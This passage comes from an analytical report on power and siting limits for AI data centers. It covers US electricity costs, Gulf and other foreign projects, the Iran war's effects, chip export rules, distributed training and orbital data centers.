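| Data center needs $4 billion of upgrades | $2.4 billion | 46 TWh | 5.2 cents |
| Utility builds the upgrades, data center never opens | $2.4 billion | 40 TWh | 6.0 cents |

FERC's guaranteed payments are meant to prevent the last case. The table assumes all customers pay the same rate, but regulators can protect households in the third case by charging the data center for its own upgrades.

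Until recently, the evidence fit the second case. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study that linked growing demand to lower average prices, and prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some analysts blame PJM's forecasts instead, since prices in Texas rose much less despite its many data centers.

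As spare capacity runs out, more utilities move from the second case to the third, so complaints about bills will probably grow even if data centers pay most of their own costs. Voters have already reacted. Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit* (2026) reports that data centers swayed elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia in November 2025.

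### Delays that grow with the industry

Grid connection studies and transformer shortages should delay data centers less in the 2030s than they do now, because grid operators can automate the studies and manufacturers can add factories. Local opposition is more likely to grow as the number of sites increases. More than 4,000 data centers operate in the United States, and developers are planning or building another 3,000, according to an estimate in a news story on the website of the radio station AM 870 The Answer. If the industry adds 28 GW a year in the early 2030s at an average of 500 MW per site, it will need 56 new sites a year, and many of the easiest sites to develop will already be taken.

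Larger campuses in thinly populated areas would have fewer neighbors to object, but they often need long transmission lines or their own power plants. Developers seem to be choosing the power plants. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American data centers from 2028.

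## Building data centers abroad

A company that can't get power or permission to build in the United States can look for a site abroad. In 2025, about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing was in the United States and less than 5% was in the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

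BloombergNEF's figures for 2035 imply that sites outside the United States would use half to two thirds of all data center electricity, if American sites average 50–70% of their capacity. Much of that electricity would go to China or to ordinary computing. Foreign sites can make up for an American shortage only if companies build more of them than BloombergNEF forecasts.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay costs $550 million, or 5.5% of that value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The ranking of countries therefore depends mostly on the time from project approval to running chips, which is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year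 longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A serious slowdown in the United States would therefore probably push some projects abroad.

### Spare power and new power

Some countries, such as Sweden, have more electricity than they need now, and others can build new plants quickly. Sweden exports roughly 30 TWh a year more than it imports, an average of 3.4 GW, which could supply about 5 GW of data centers at 70% utilization. This would be a one-time gain, and Sweden's neighbors would have to replace the power they now buy.

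The Gulf states and India are in the second group and could keep adding data centers through the 2030s. China has spare power and the world's fastest construction, but US export controls keep the best American chips out of the country.

### What the Gulf has announced and what is running

The largest foreign project for American AI companies is a campus in Abu Dhabi, UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a planned capacity of 5 GW. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and OpenAI will use the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, the main developer is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025.

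| | Announced | Running in late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 0 MW in Epoch AI's November update | 200 MW in December 2026, 1 GW around January 2028 |
| Humain, all sites | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | No figure | Several projects of 50 to 250 MW |
| Humain's campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW | Under construction | First phase in late 2027 |

The dates for Abu Dhabi are estimates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, and the evidence for them is thin. The latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of the other eight. Epoch AI inferred the December date partly from a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year late.

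Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data centers of all kinds in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain's projects are still small compared with its targets. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on the first 100 MW at Oxagon. A contractor is expanding another project from 50 to 250 MW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). Humain also plans 84 MW with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Even if none of these projects overlap, they total about 430 MW.

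Customers have been slow to commit to the Oxagon campus. The first was the Dutch cloud company Nebius, which signed a preliminary agreement in October for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the project's planned capacity as 360 MW, which may be only an early part of the 1.5 GW.

Money is also tighter than it was. Hancock reports that the sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is preparing to sell shares by 2029 and hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, the new fund would pay for about 53 MW, or perhaps a few hundred megawatts with borrowed money.

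If both countries met all their targets, they would have about 11 GW by the mid-2030s. By McKinsey's figures, American developers are starting almost 30 GW a year, or about 11 GW every four or five months.

### Where the Gulf's power comes from

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That implies average demand of about 20 GW today. Gas plants generate most of the country's electricity, and the 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant supplies about a quarter. Demand is much lower in winter, when people need little air conditioning, but data centers also need power in summer, when demand is high.

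The UAE is also building the largest round-the-clock solar project so far. The state-owned companies Masdar and EWEC plan to spend about $6 billion on 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which would supply a steady 1 GW starting in 2027. The design is close to the low-cost one described earlier for American sites. The project should need less backup power because the Gulf has fewer cloudy weeks than most of the United States.

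Saudi Arabia generates nearly all its electricity from gas and oil. It is adding large solar farms, but its new gas plants will still need turbines.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) argues that the Gulf would probably never have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. Its economies make up only around 2% of world GDP, and its grids and workforces are small. The essay also cites GovAI researcher Amelia Michael's finding that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. AI companies may plan sites in the Gulf partly to stay on good terms with investors from the region.

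### How the Iran war changed the plans

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

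By September, Emirati officials were revising the 5 GW plan. Four sources told Reuters that the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. The first phase should continue with some extra protection, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the sites would make each one a smaller target but require more substations and power lines.

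War insurance could become a large expense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war coverage rose nineteenfold to $5 million. If that is a yearly premium, insuring Stargate UAE at that rate for the $37.9 billion Epoch AI expects it to cost would take $1.9 billion a year, about three times the power bill of a 1 GW American data center.

Their own scenarios are milder. If the war delays projects by six months and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year, returns in the UAE fall 1.7% below those in the United States. With a one-year delay and insurance at 1%, they fall 7.8% below, and the UAE drops to sixth place. These gaps seem surprisingly small. The scenarios leave out the chance that a missile destroys the site or that OpenAI's customers lose service, which may worry a company more than the cost of insurance.

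The war also raised costs elsewhere. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping and cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and by April gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by around 70%. American gas prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't get more of its gas. Epoch AI expected data centers in Europe and Asia to keep running but thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones from being built. A rise that large would take a bigger shock than April's. If power is 7% of a data center's cost, as in Epoch AI's American model, a 70% increase in the price of power adds about 5% to the total, though the effect is larger where power was already expensive.

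Epoch AI thought losing Gulf investment might matter more than losing data centers. However, it put that investment at only tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI spending that could soon exceed $1 trillion. Gulf investment seems to be continuing so far. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share of a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

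### Which chips can leave the United States

A foreign data center with plenty of power is of little use to an AI company without American chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. In July 2026 it relaxed the rules for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Emirati government and a list of approved companies import advanced chips without a license. Two Emirati AI companies on the list must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. G42 appears to be one of them, because Hancock reports that its license-free access ends in 2027 unless it changes its structure, and that its executives have discussed selling a majority stake to US companies. Saudi Arabia doesn't have this exemption yet.

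Chip quotas could slow the Abu Dhabi campus more than power does. Epoch AI says reported agreements would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips account for a little over 200 MW, so buying enough chips for a full gigawatt would take almost five years at that rate. Epoch AI's date of January 2028 is realistic only if the July rule lifted the quota or if newer chips use much more power each.

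Elsewhere the rules have become stricter. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt, although the exporter has to report the sale. Microsoft or Google can therefore still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a local operator has to wait for one.

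The same rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing to Chinese companies. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw roughly 1 MW. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as much closer scrutiny of third-party data centers. Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent a lot of computing in Southeast Asia. If they have to leave, American tenants could take over their sites, which already have power.

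### Asia, Brazil, Canada and the Nordic countries

BloombergNEF studied Brazil, India, Indonesia and Malaysia as emerging data center markets. It found that fast grid access can have a drawback where coal supplies much of the power, because connecting data centers quickly then means burning more coal unless clean capacity also grows. In the table, the times for India, Canada and Finland come from the range that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for most countries. Most of the other figures are approximate.

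| | Power available | Time to connect or open | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 500 GW of plants, with tens of gigawatts added each year | 2–3 years, sometimes far longer | Slow approvals |
| Malaysia | Spare gas and coal capacity, though data centers have contracted for about 6 GW | About 1 year on the main utility's fast track | Chip licenses; limited gas and water |
| Indonesia | Surplus coal power on Java | No figure | Chip licenses; emissions |
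| Brazil | Surplus wind and solar, about a fifth of it wasted in 2025 | No figure | Weak lines between the windy northeast and the cities |
| Canada | Hydropower and cheap gas | 2–3 years | Provinces ration grid access |
| Nordic countries | Hydropower, wind and nuclear | 2–3 years in Finland | Small grids |

India has the most room to grow. If its projects opened a year sooner, it would rise from fifth place to second in the Carnegie ranking. But the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW data center there. OpenAI got the first 147 MW at Abilene running in 13 months.

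Canada is a harder alternative for an American company than it seems, because its provinces have become protective of their electricity. Alberta received requests for more than 16 GW and limited new large customers to a combined 1.2 GW through 2028. Developers can exceed that limit mainly by bringing their own power plants, as in Texas. Brazil, by contrast, wastes wind and solar power because its transmission lines are full. A data center next to the wind farms could use some of that power, but it would need another source on calm nights.

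### The same turbines and transformers

Building data centers abroad helps most when local opposition or a slow grid holds up American projects, and least when factories are sold out, because moving a project doesn't increase the supply of gas turbines. Suppose manufacturers can supply data centers with 25 GW of turbines a year. If American developers can install all of them, sending 5 GW to Abu Dhabi leaves 20 GW for the United States and the world total stays the same. If permits and pipelines limit American developers to 20 GW, installing the other 5 GW abroad raises the world total by that amount.

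Countries compete most directly for large turbines when their grids run at the same frequency, because 50-hertz and 60-hertz models differ. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and much of Canada use 60 hertz, like the United States, so they can buy the same models. The UAE and India use 50 hertz and need different models, but the same few foundries cast the blades for both. Large transformers are also in short supply worldwide, though Gulf and Asian utilities buy more freely from Chinese factories than American utilities do.

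The gain is clearest where a site uses power that would otherwise go to waste, or solar panels and batteries that tariffs make more expensive in the United States. If the Gulf adds 2 GW a year in the early 2030s, as its targets imply, and each of the six places in the table adds 0.5 to 1 GW a year for American AI companies, the total would be roughly 5 to 8 GW a year, or 18–29% of the yearly growth McKinsey expects in the United States. If half of that capacity uses equipment that American sites would otherwise have bought, the net gain would be 2.5 to 4 GW a year, enough to ease a shortage but not to replace American construction.

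### Splitting one training run across distant sites

AI companies can already serve customers from many medium-sized data centers. Training a single large model is harder to spread out, because the chips have to combine their results constantly. If a company could train a model across distant data centers, it wouldn't need to find several gigawatts of power in one place.

Epoch AI illustrated this in October 2025 with a hypothetical 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometers apart and averaging around 830 MW each. In the usual method, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), average them, and all apply the result.

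The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not on how many chips each site has. Take a model with 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each. One full set of changes is 10 terabytes, or 80 terabits, and each site has to send about twice that to complete the averaging. Over a connection of 20 terabits per second this takes

160 terabits ÷ 20 terabits per second = 8 seconds

If the computing in each step takes a minute, waiting for the exchange wastes about 12% of the time. The sites can reduce this waste by starting the next step before the exchange finishes, or by exchanging changes less often, at some risk to the model's quality. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 5,000 km of fiber in about 0.025 seconds.

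Splitting the training run across sites does not ease a worldwide shortage of power plants, because the run still needs 10 GW in total. It helps a company use sites with 800 MW of spare capacity, which are much easier to find than a single site with 10 GW. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they split runs this way. They still seem able to build larger sites, since the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

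### Data centers in orbit

A data center satellite in the right orbit gets almost constant sunlight and needs no grid connection. SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million of them, and Google has said it will launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that launch prices have to fall to about $200 per kilogram for power in orbit to cost about as much as power on the ground, which could perhaps happen by the mid-2030s. If a satellite weighs 20 kg per kilowatt, roughly like SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a gigawatt of satellites weighs 20,000 tons. Launching them would cost $4 billion at Google's target price and $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, a low price in 2025. Cooling is the main engineering doubt, because there is no air to carry heat away. A radiator at 27°C gives off about 0.8 kW per square meter, counting both sides, so a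 gigawatt needs over a square kilometer of radiators. Radiation can also damage the chips, and broken chips are hard to replace. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to add much before the late 2030s, which is too late to help with a shortage around 2030.

### Who controls a foreign data center

The usual security objection to building in the Gulf is that chips or trained models could end up in China. The department that made the deal responds in its Federal Register notice that the UAE enforces its own export controls and that an American export control officer works there, but this is the department's own judgment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks. The rule also promises favorable treatment for MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm that used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family for a $2 billion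 investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Phillips-Robins and colleagues object more broadly that the countries hosting AI data centers will influence how people use AI, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. A host government could also threaten to cut off the power. Defenders of the Gulf projects reply that the United States has leverage too, because the owners will need new American chips every few years. This leverage is stronger while the sites are small, because once an AI company depends on several gigawatts of data centers in one country, withholding chips would hurt the company as well as its host.

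Since Iran's attacks, Gulf governments have been asking whether an alliance with Washington protects their data centers or makes them targets, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the strikes were meant to create hesitation and failed. Funding and construction since then mostly support that argument, though the plan to scatter the Abu Dhabi campus suggests that officials did hesitate about its design.

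American politicians may also dislike seeing investment go abroad. The UAE has promised to match its own projects with investments in American AI infrastructure, and it reaffirmed that promise in July, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026). If the UAE keeps its promise, each project in Abu Dhabi would come with money for American sites, but developers would still have to find power for those sites.

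AI companies could avoid many of these problems by building in Finland or Canada. Returns there are close to those in the United States, and both countries are far from a war in the Gulf, but neither has offered anyone a 5 GW campus.
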